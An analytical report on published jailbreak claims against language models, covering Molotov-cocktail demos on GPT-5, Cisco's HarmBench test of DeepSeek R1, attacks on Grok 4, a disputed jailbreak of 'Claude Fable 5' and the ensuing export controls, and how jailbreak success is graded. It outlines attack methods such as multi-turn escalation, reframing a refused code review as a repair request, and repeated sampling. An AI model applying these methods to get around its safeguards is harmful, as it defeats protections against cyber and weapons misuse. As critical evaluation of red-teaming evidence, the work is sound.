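The choice of a Molotov cocktail as the test also limits what the reports can show. SecurityWeek called this a common way to prove a jailbreak, and Tenable called the Molotov cocktail an explosive, although it is an incendiary weapon. It is easy to recognise, and people had already got GPT-4 to describe something similar in 2023. Neither NeuralTrust nor Tenable reported testing GPT-5 on biological weapons, which had been a priority for OpenAI's testers.

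### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Security companies were already publishing such reports before GPT-5. The most widely quoted came from Cisco, which tested DeepSeek R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Fortune (2025), Cisco published it on 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1's release.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automated program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and both software and people checked the results. R1 gave an affirmative answer to all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

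The 100% attack success rate means that the program found a jailbreak for every request, not that every attempt worked. Cisco counted affirmative answers as successes, so the rate doesn't show whether the answers were correct. It also doesn't measure the same model's heavy political censorship, described earlier.

Cisco ran the same test on other models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives attack success rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism reported 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. The test used 50 requests, so the two-request difference between R1 and Llama 3.1 could easily be chance, but the 37-request difference between R1 and o1 is too large for that.

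Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test gives little support for this, since it did not vary the training method, and Llama 3.1, which is not known for being cheap to train, did almost as badly. A reader commenting on Cisco's page offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no effort into safety.

This was a better test than either Molotov cocktail demonstration because Cisco drew 50 requests at random from a public list, stated how it measured success and compared several models. Cisco also set each model to its most predictable mode to make the results reproducible. But it did not publish the requests or the attack program with its article, and readers asked for examples and the procedure.

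### Grok 4 in July 2025

NeuralTrust had used Echo Chamber, its own technique from the GPT-5 report, against Grok 4 a month earlier. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* reported that NeuralTrust had jailbroken it by combining Echo Chamber with Crescendo. NeuralTrust had described Echo Chamber on 23 June, before Grok 4 was released.

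NeuralTrust tested Grok 4 by hand through its API from 9 to 11 July. The company tried three illegal objectives, restarted the conversation between attempts, and counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave step-by-step harmful output. According to SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken*, the method worked 67% of the time for Molotov cocktails, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin.

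These rates make the Grok 4 report more informative than the one on GPT-5. They also suggest that the model was more resistant on the more dangerous subject, though such small manual tests are imprecise, since two successes in three attempts would give 67%.

SecurityWeek later reported that Grok 4 "fell" in two days and GPT-5 fell to the same researchers in 24 hours. Readers can infer almost nothing about the two models from that difference, because by August NeuralTrust had a tested method and a report to adapt. Jordà wrote that the GPT-5 work followed the structure of the Grok 4 study. 0DIN later scaled up the approach by running its whole catalogue of jailbreaks on each new model.

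The OECD's database of AI incidents also includes the demonstrations. *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) classifies the Grok 4 test as an incident in which harm was "realized", because the model produced dangerous content. *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) similarly treats the instructions NeuralTrust obtained as harmful content that directly resulted from using the system. The summary of the GPT-5 case is AI-generated and does not identify anybody who was hurt. A count of incidents in such a database would therefore include demonstrations published by security companies.

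### Larger tests in 2026

By 2026 Cisco was publishing much more detailed reports. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. It came out on 27 May and was not tied to any one launch.

Single-prompt attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, and attacks in longer conversations succeeded 24.68% of the time. The corresponding rates were 2.19% and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These results support NeuralTrust's argument that checking each message separately is not enough. They may also explain how GPT-5 could do acceptably on StrongReject and still produce what Tenable was seeking after four questions.

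Three Amazon models, by contrast, were more vulnerable to single prompts than to conversations. About 34% of single-prompt attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded, but only 7.89% of attacks in conversations did. Since an attacker in a conversation could send just one message, the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but weaker evidence of how much harder it is for a model to resist attacks in a long conversation.

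Conley and Chang also found that switching on reasoning could matter more than the choice of model. It reduced the attack success rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. GPT-5 switches between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, so NeuralTrust's success against gpt-5-chat may not carry over to the reasoning model.

Unlike the reports of August 2025, *Proprietary Problems* gives margins of error and states its limits clearly. It tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were effective, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in real life. The margins for the conversations are probably somewhat too narrow, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average and attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

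Research organisations also publish such tests. *Security Stress Test*, a report from the non-profit FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers could bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model than R1, 98% to 100% of the time. The attacks covered more serious subjects than a Molotov cocktail, including chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. FAR.AI has no security product to sell, but it found the same problem that companies with products to sell had been reporting for over a year, which is that old weaknesses persist in new models.

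### Selling the remedy

The security companies sell remedies for the problems they report. SPLX's page advertises red-teaming, prompt hardening and filters, and ends with an offer of a free scan. Jordà recommended red-teaming and an "AI gateway", both of which NeuralTrust offers. Tenable called products like its own AI Exposure "vitally important". Cisco recommended third-party guardrails and said its method resembled the one in its AI Defense product. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco had acquired much of its expertise by buying the start-up Robust Intelligence the year before the R1 test.

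Even OpenAI's own challenge produced advertising. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, used its announcement to promote its governance platform to businesses.

This interest affects which findings get published, though it doesn't make them false. A company that spent a day failing to jailbreak GPT-5 would have had little to publish, so readers mostly see the successes. The interest also affects how companies describe their results. SPLX wrote that its prompt hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", especially in security and business alignment. Those two scores rose, but the safety score fell, and the overall score was lower than with the basic prompt.

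OpenAI and Microsoft had an interest too, since they were selling GPT-5 when they praised its safety, and they decided which tests to report. In response to the security companies' reports, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed CyberScoop to StrongReject and said that the company was continually improving its safeguards. OpenAI did not dispute the Molotov cocktail instructions or explain SPLX's scores.

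The best defence of the security companies is that they find real faults at a useful time. CyberScoop reported that researchers had already found many of GPT-5's weaknesses in older models, and developers had patched them there. A buyer would want to know this before replacing an older model. Tenable pointed out that a company's employees might already be using GPT-5, whatever the company had decided. A more careful study in November would have been too late for them.

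The advice was also mostly sound. OpenAI itself told developers that they might need extra safeguards around gpt-oss to match the protection in its own products, and its tests had already shown that the models did worse in long conversations. Filters add expense and can slow down replies, but a company that handles customers' data may reasonably accept those drawbacks.

Buyers most need to know how well their own application would resist an attack, which a test of the raw model doesn't measure. In SPLX's test, adding a basic system prompt raised GPT-5's overall score by 46 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in any of the three settings. Buyers would therefore learn more from attacking their own configuration than from a model's launch-week score. SPLX sells that kind of testing, so this conclusion also serves its commercial interest.

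## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: checking a disputed claim

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. The two had the same weights and differed only in their safeguards, so anyone who fully jailbroke Fable 5 would have had the restricted model.

That mattered because Mythos 5 was very good at hacking. In one test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's code into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, succeeded in 8.8%.

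### What testers found before the launch

A monitor checks Fable 5's internal activity in every conversation for signs of cybersecurity misuse and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back to Opus 4.8.

The cybersecurity block does not always come immediately. In a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. A screenshot from an early turn could therefore show Fable 5 doing real hacking work in a session that the safeguards later stopped.

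Most of the more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing that Anthropic cited at launch went into attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards. Participants in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan made about 100,000 attempts on that model and found two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task. Anthropic estimated the number of hours from those attempts. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which worked.

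Participants had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

Professional testers got further. AISI attacked the launch version of the cybersecurity safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, and it worked on only one of the harder tasks. Anthropic expected its classifiers to survive "several days of continuous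 attack by top red team experts".

It was therefore believable from the start that someone could get Fable 5 to answer a few hacking questions a day after launch. A claim to have removed the safeguards altogether would have contradicted nearly all the testing and would have needed much better evidence.

### Pliny's post

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), in Fortune, have the same timestamp, 5:00 pm UTC (1:00 pm Eastern time) on 9 June. Pliny posted the jailbreak claim roughly 25 and a half hours later, at about 6:30 pm UTC on 10 June.

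Other accounts are vaguer about the timing. The headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states the jailbreak as fact but gives no exact interval. According to alphasignalai's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, Pliny posted the alleged system prompt within about a day of the launch and the jailbreak thread the next day, so a reader could easily conclude that the thread appeared two days after launch.

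Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 with multi-agent prompting, in which several AI agents work on the attack together. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny posted several screenshots as evidence and said the method had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Some of these subjects test the safeguards better than others. None of the classifiers Anthropic described covers psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject could only show that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals. An answer on hacking or chemistry would be stronger evidence, because the classifiers should have caught a dangerous one. It is unclear whether explosives counted as chemistry.

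The alleged system prompt had 1,585 lines and about 120,000 characters. It was poor evidence of a jailbreak because, as Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* points out, the most important safeguard isn't in the prompt.

Outsiders could check only the core of the leaked prompt, because Anthropic publishes that part of its system prompts. When Willison looked into the later Fable 5.1, its instructions also included, according to the model's output, unpublished blocks for features such as web search, memory and file creation. A second extraction by someone who had not seen Pliny's text would help confirm the unpublished parts, as von Hagen's did with Bing Chat.

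A reader commenting on Schneier on Security wrote that Pliny's success with Fable 5 was no surprise, because Pliny had jailbroken just about every model or extracted its system prompt. That record is a good reason to take the claim seriously, but much of it consists of getting past refusal training. Fable 5's strongest protection was its classifiers, and Pliny had got only about halfway through the 2025 challenge against Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

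### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. This is plausible because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, but only Anthropic had the logs to confirm it. SecurityWeek's article does not identify the model that produced them. If it was Opus 4.8, Pliny may have jailbroken that model instead. That would be a real but less important result, because Anthropic's automated attacker had already got Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of its tasks.

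Anthropic also said that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources. This was the easiest claim for outsiders to check, because they could look for the same information in a textbook or online.

Anthropic's technical argument was that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which left the classifiers in place. Outsiders could confirm that the classifiers existed and worked on ordinary requests, because users saw a notice when one triggered a fallback. But a classifier that runs separately from the model can still miss something. If Fable 5 wrote an answer about hacking, the classifiers did not block it, either because the answer was harmless or because the prompt caused them to miss it. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being right about what the answers contained.

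Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting a model to give an answer it has refused to give is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, which partly supports Pliny's claim. Anthropic used a narrower definition, under which a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. On 30 June, Anthropic used the word more broadly, describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. If those included Pliny's, much of the disagreement was about the definition.

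Anthropic said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. We have only Anthropic's word for this, and a review can find only what its methods detect. A prompt disguised well enough to evade a classifier might also evade an automated search of the logs.

Anthropic's logs of Pliny's sessions could have shown which model wrote each answer. But Anthropic says it deletes Fable 5 traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, so the logs were due for deletion around 10 July. Unless it made an exception, even an auditor with full access could not have settled the dispute after that.

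### From a screenshot to a test

The first step in checking a claim like Pliny's is to establish which model answered. A screenshot can leave out the fallback notice, and in a multi-agent method other models may write part of the text. An uncropped recording of the session would help, but the developer's logs are the best evidence.

Even the user may not know everything the system did. Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, meant to keep it from helping rivals develop frontier AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, this safeguard could alter a request or steer the model without telling the user. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. The subjects of Pliny's screenshots should not have triggered the original safeguard, but someone testing Fable 5 on AI research that week could have been misled.

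A full transcript matters because an excerpt can look far worse than the whole answer. A paper on jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic reported a 43% success rate and showed the opening of what appeared to be bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the complete answers contained nothing anyone could act on. A transcript of Pliny's sessions would also show whether Pliny had supplied the important details in the prompts, and whether the classifiers activated after the part in the screenshot.

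The number of attempts matters just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method with a 1% success rate has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

They also showed that repeating a harmful request can work without any jailbreak. They gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without changing the wording. For half of the requests, an automated grader judged at least one answer to be specific and convincing. Anyone claiming a jailbreak should therefore report how often the plain request works as well as how often the jailbreak does. SecurityWeek's account of Pliny's post gives neither rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the success came from the method and how much from repeated attempts.

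Another person should then be able to repeat the result. There was little time to try, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June under US export controls, about two days after the post. The model returned on 1 July with an improved classifier, so failing to repeat the result after that would not have disproved the original claim.

AISI's result is the closest thing to an independent replication. It confirms that skilled testers could get Fable 5 to answer some hacking questions at launch. However, AISI used its own methods and reported a result only for cybersecurity, so its result can't confirm Pliny's other examples.

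### Whether the answers were any good

Even a repeatable answer from the right model may be useless. Souly and colleagues built StrongReject, the benchmark OpenAI later used for GPT-5, because they suspected that researchers were greatly exaggerating how well their jailbreaks worked. Many earlier tests counted anything other than a refusal as a success, including incoherent answers.

StrongReject has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. For any other answer, the grader uses a language model to rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages them.

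To test the StrongReject grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while StrongReject overestimated them by only 0.01. They then tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, including GPT-4o. Most scored poorly, which showed that many individual jailbreaks were overrated. The models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each request would have scored 0.95 or more on every model.

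They also found that the jailbreaks best at getting past refusals tended to make the models less capable, even on harmless exam questions, which was a reason for the poor answers. Disguising a question in a code, for example, can prevent the model from understanding it properly.

The choice of grader still makes a large difference to the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the answers in three ways. For each grader, the table shows the share of 150 cases marked as successes and the average for all eight attacks.

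| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | StrongReject's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best attack by two of the measures and the worst by the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The crudest grader counted those answers as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal.

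*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human judgments on two sets of answers, 730 in all. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best, agreeing with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongReject came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The team that created JADES also built the first set, which might have favoured it, but JADES did best on the second set too.

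Even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed answers in the first set as successes. Suppose someone generates 50 useless answers and shows only the one the grader scores highest. If the grader's errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one answer will pass. A good grader therefore doesn't remove the need to report the number of attempts.

A convincing answer may also be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that requires answers to be relevant, factually correct, complete enough to use, and in the right order where order matters. This is the right standard for judging whether Pliny's answers could have helped an attacker, but, as the paper acknowledges, it is too strict for judging whether the model should have refused, since a model should not attempt some requests even if its answer would be wrong.

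Readers can no longer safely assume that a jailbroken answer is poor. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much capability models lose when jailbroken, and found little or no loss from the best jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark score. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost an average of 7.7%, and only 2% under the strongest attack.

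Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their result is inconvenient for the company because it means developers can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. But they used multiple-choice science questions, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task. Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.6, so it would probably lose even less on ordinary questions. The poor quality of jailbroken answers in 2024 is therefore not a reason to dismiss Pliny's screenshots.

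Even if an answer is correct, a tester still has to compare it with what people could get elsewhere. Anthropic did this for the Amazon report that preceded the export controls by running the same tasks on eight weaker models. All eight, including Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one attack demonstration. The same method would work for Pliny's examples. A tester could put each question to Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model, then ask an expert whether Fable 5's answer added anything. SecurityWeek's article does not mention such a comparison.

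On this evidence, Pliny probably got Fable 5 past some of its refusals, since Anthropic said as much when describing the method. But Pliny did not show that the classifiers had failed on anything dangerous, and Anthropic did not publish enough to prove that they had worked. "Jailbroken within days" is defensible as a description of the refusals, but most readers would take it to mean that the public could now use Mythos 5.

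### Proof that is safe to publish

These checks are harder to meet for more serious jailbreaks. A complete transcript of a correct, repeatable answer about making a weapon would be excellent evidence, but it would also give every reader the jailbreak method and the answer. A responsible person who found such a jailbreak would publish very little, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether they had proof.

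Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. That means researchers can publish the answers without adding to the danger, but also that success on those questions can't demonstrate uplift.

Harmless questions can provide some of the missing evidence. *The Jailbreak Tax* and Zhu and colleagues both used them to measure how capable a model remained after a jailbreak. Fable 5 allowed another test, because its classifiers blocked most biology and chemistry questions, in principle including ordinary schoolwork. If Pliny had repeatedly got Fable 5 itself to answer a harmless biology question that normally fell back to Opus 4.8, that would have shown a way past a classifier without helping anyone do harm. It would not have shown that the same method worked on dangerous questions, which Anthropic's classifiers might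 recognise more easily.

For dangerous questions, someone has to check the evidence in private. On 30 June, nearly three weeks after Pliny's post, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. This keeps the method private but leaves the developer to judge its own product. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a verdict from a body such as AISI, whose findings in the system card describe what a jailbreak achieved without revealing how it worked.

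Anthropic had less reason for secrecy about Pliny's examples. The screenshots were already public, and the company considered Fable 5's answers general information. It could have published a list of sources for the same information without giving an attacker anything new.

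## Claude Fable 5: withdrawal, return and a scale for severity

Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, and withdrew the model in response. Pliny had posted the jailbreak claim two days earlier, and some accounts attribute the order to Pliny. Anthropic instead attributes it to a report in which Amazon researchers described a way past the model's safeguards.

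### Eighteen days of export controls

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

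The order still allowed Americans to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

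A social-media claim that Fable 5 disappeared again on 2 July seems to be false. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, which covers news from that day, reports the model's return but no second withdrawal. On 29 July FAR.AI published a test of Fable 5's safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Commerce had often used is-informed letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use one to control who may use an AI model. Harvard Law Review asked whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. House members also questioned the legal authority in a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

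### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic privately sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it for repairs instead. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

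Anthropic's description of the same work sounds a little more alarming. The company says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions are compatible, because an obvious way to test a repair is to attack the software and see whether the attack still works. The same code could work against a system whose owner has not installed the repair.

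Amazon's method had little in common with the one claimed in Pliny's post, which used several AI agents and was said to produce answers on subjects from chemistry to psychological manipulation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, as far as the company understood, someone had shared with the government one potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. That description matches Amazon's method and not Pliny's.

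Moussouris and Anthropic disagree about whether to call it a jailbreak. Moussouris says helping someone repair code "is not a guardrail bypass". Anthropic calls it a borderline case, in which the technique unblocked something the classifiers block only as a precaution. Fable 5 gave the researchers help it had refused when they described the task differently, so this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but a minor one.

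Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was minor is a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said on the day of the order that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

The comparison is good evidence that the output in the Amazon report gave an attacker no uplift. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws were all known or planted, and Anthropic described those it had seen as relatively simple. The test therefore can't show what the technique would have obtained on harder targets. Officials had reason to ask about this because Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5.

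### The government's own reasons

Officials have said very little. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The legal grounds were broad. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* cites a provision on emerging and foundational technologies, and PYMNTS reports that Lutnick relied on laws covering civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

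The fullest explanation came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency responsible for export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that a House committee had asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed the order to the government's own assessment of how risky it would be for the model to spread.

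Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which is also part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already believed that on 12 June, its view can hardly have been the reason for the order, and if it reached that view later, the government issued the order before its own testers had finished. Kessler also said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

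In his 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. The word "now" suggests that the new safeguards had changed the assessment, but Lutnick gave no details. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether national security was the real motive.

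The Amazon report is still the best explanation for the timing. Anthropic names it, and press reports agree. However, the explanation rests mostly on the account of Anthropic, which received the order, and no official quoted here has confirmed it.

### Acting before anyone has checked

The case for acting at once is that officials had to decide before anyone knew what the technique could do. If it had worked on hard targets, anyone with a subscription could have had the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Officials could lift a suspension later, but they might not be able to undo the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Suppose they thought there was a 1% chance that waiting a few weeks would allow an attack costing $100 billion. The expected loss from waiting would be $1 billion, which might well exceed the cost of switching off a model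 that customers had used for only three days.

Officials also had reason not to take Anthropic's word, since the company wanted to keep selling the model. Besides the Amazon finding, they had another warning in Anthropic's disclosure at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

But this argument applies to nearly every powerful model, because testers keep finding narrow jailbreaks and a small chance of disaster can justify a suspension each time. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A government that wants to act under uncertainty therefore needs a threshold for how bad the early evidence has to look, and a model repairing flawed code would be a low threshold.

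The order was also a poor fit for the danger. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the order restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak because they already had the restricted abilities. In principle, Anthropic could have used a narrower remedy and temporarily sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did with most biology and chemistry requests. But those would have had to include a lot of ordinary code repair, because the weakness was in that area.

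Moussouris objects that the order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Defenders repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers help with this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. There was a precedent in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" that accidentally covered vulnerability reporting and attack response. Moussouris spent years in the US expert group that helped win exemptions.

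Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so her opinion carries more weight than theirs on the details. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and her argument that defenders need these tools doesn't settle whether the bypass would have worked for something worse.

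A pause of two or three days would have been much easier to defend than the 18-day pause. Anthropic had its first comparison with other models on the day of the order, and CAISI could have repeated it on the same tasks and then on harder ones.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

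The tradeoff was more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase affects a lot of people. If one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, wrongly blocking one more harmless request in every 1,000 would stop about ten harmless requests for each request from an attacker.

These false alarms came on top of an already wide safety margin, which Anthropic had made much larger for Fable 5's launch than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic set out where it lies by sorting cybersecurity requests into four groups:

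| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
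| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, managing patches | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the low-risk group, which supports Anthropic's view that the technique reached only into the safety margin. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it routine defensive work, but it also lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. The amount of manual work in Amazon's method may distinguish the demonstration from high-risk exploit development.

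Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. If Anthropic's 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, at least for this one technique, but the extra false alarms do make the model less useful for defence, as she warned. After the model's return, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries carry on.

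The 99% covers only the method that Amazon reported, so a different disguise for the same request might succeed more often. FAR.AI looked more broadly, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5's safeguards held, while two competitors' models could be jailbroken for less than $300 each. This is evidence that the safeguards work as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed, since the test came after the change.

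### What Anthropic promised the government

Along with the new classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own staff on hand during testing. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

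Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Lutnick reportedly described the terms more firmly in a letter to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety quotes him as writing that the company "has agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". The letter also mentions working together on future releases and reporting malicious activity.

An executive order of 2 June had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. After the Fable 5 episode, companies were under more pressure to take part. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted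 partners at the government's request, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### A scale for severity

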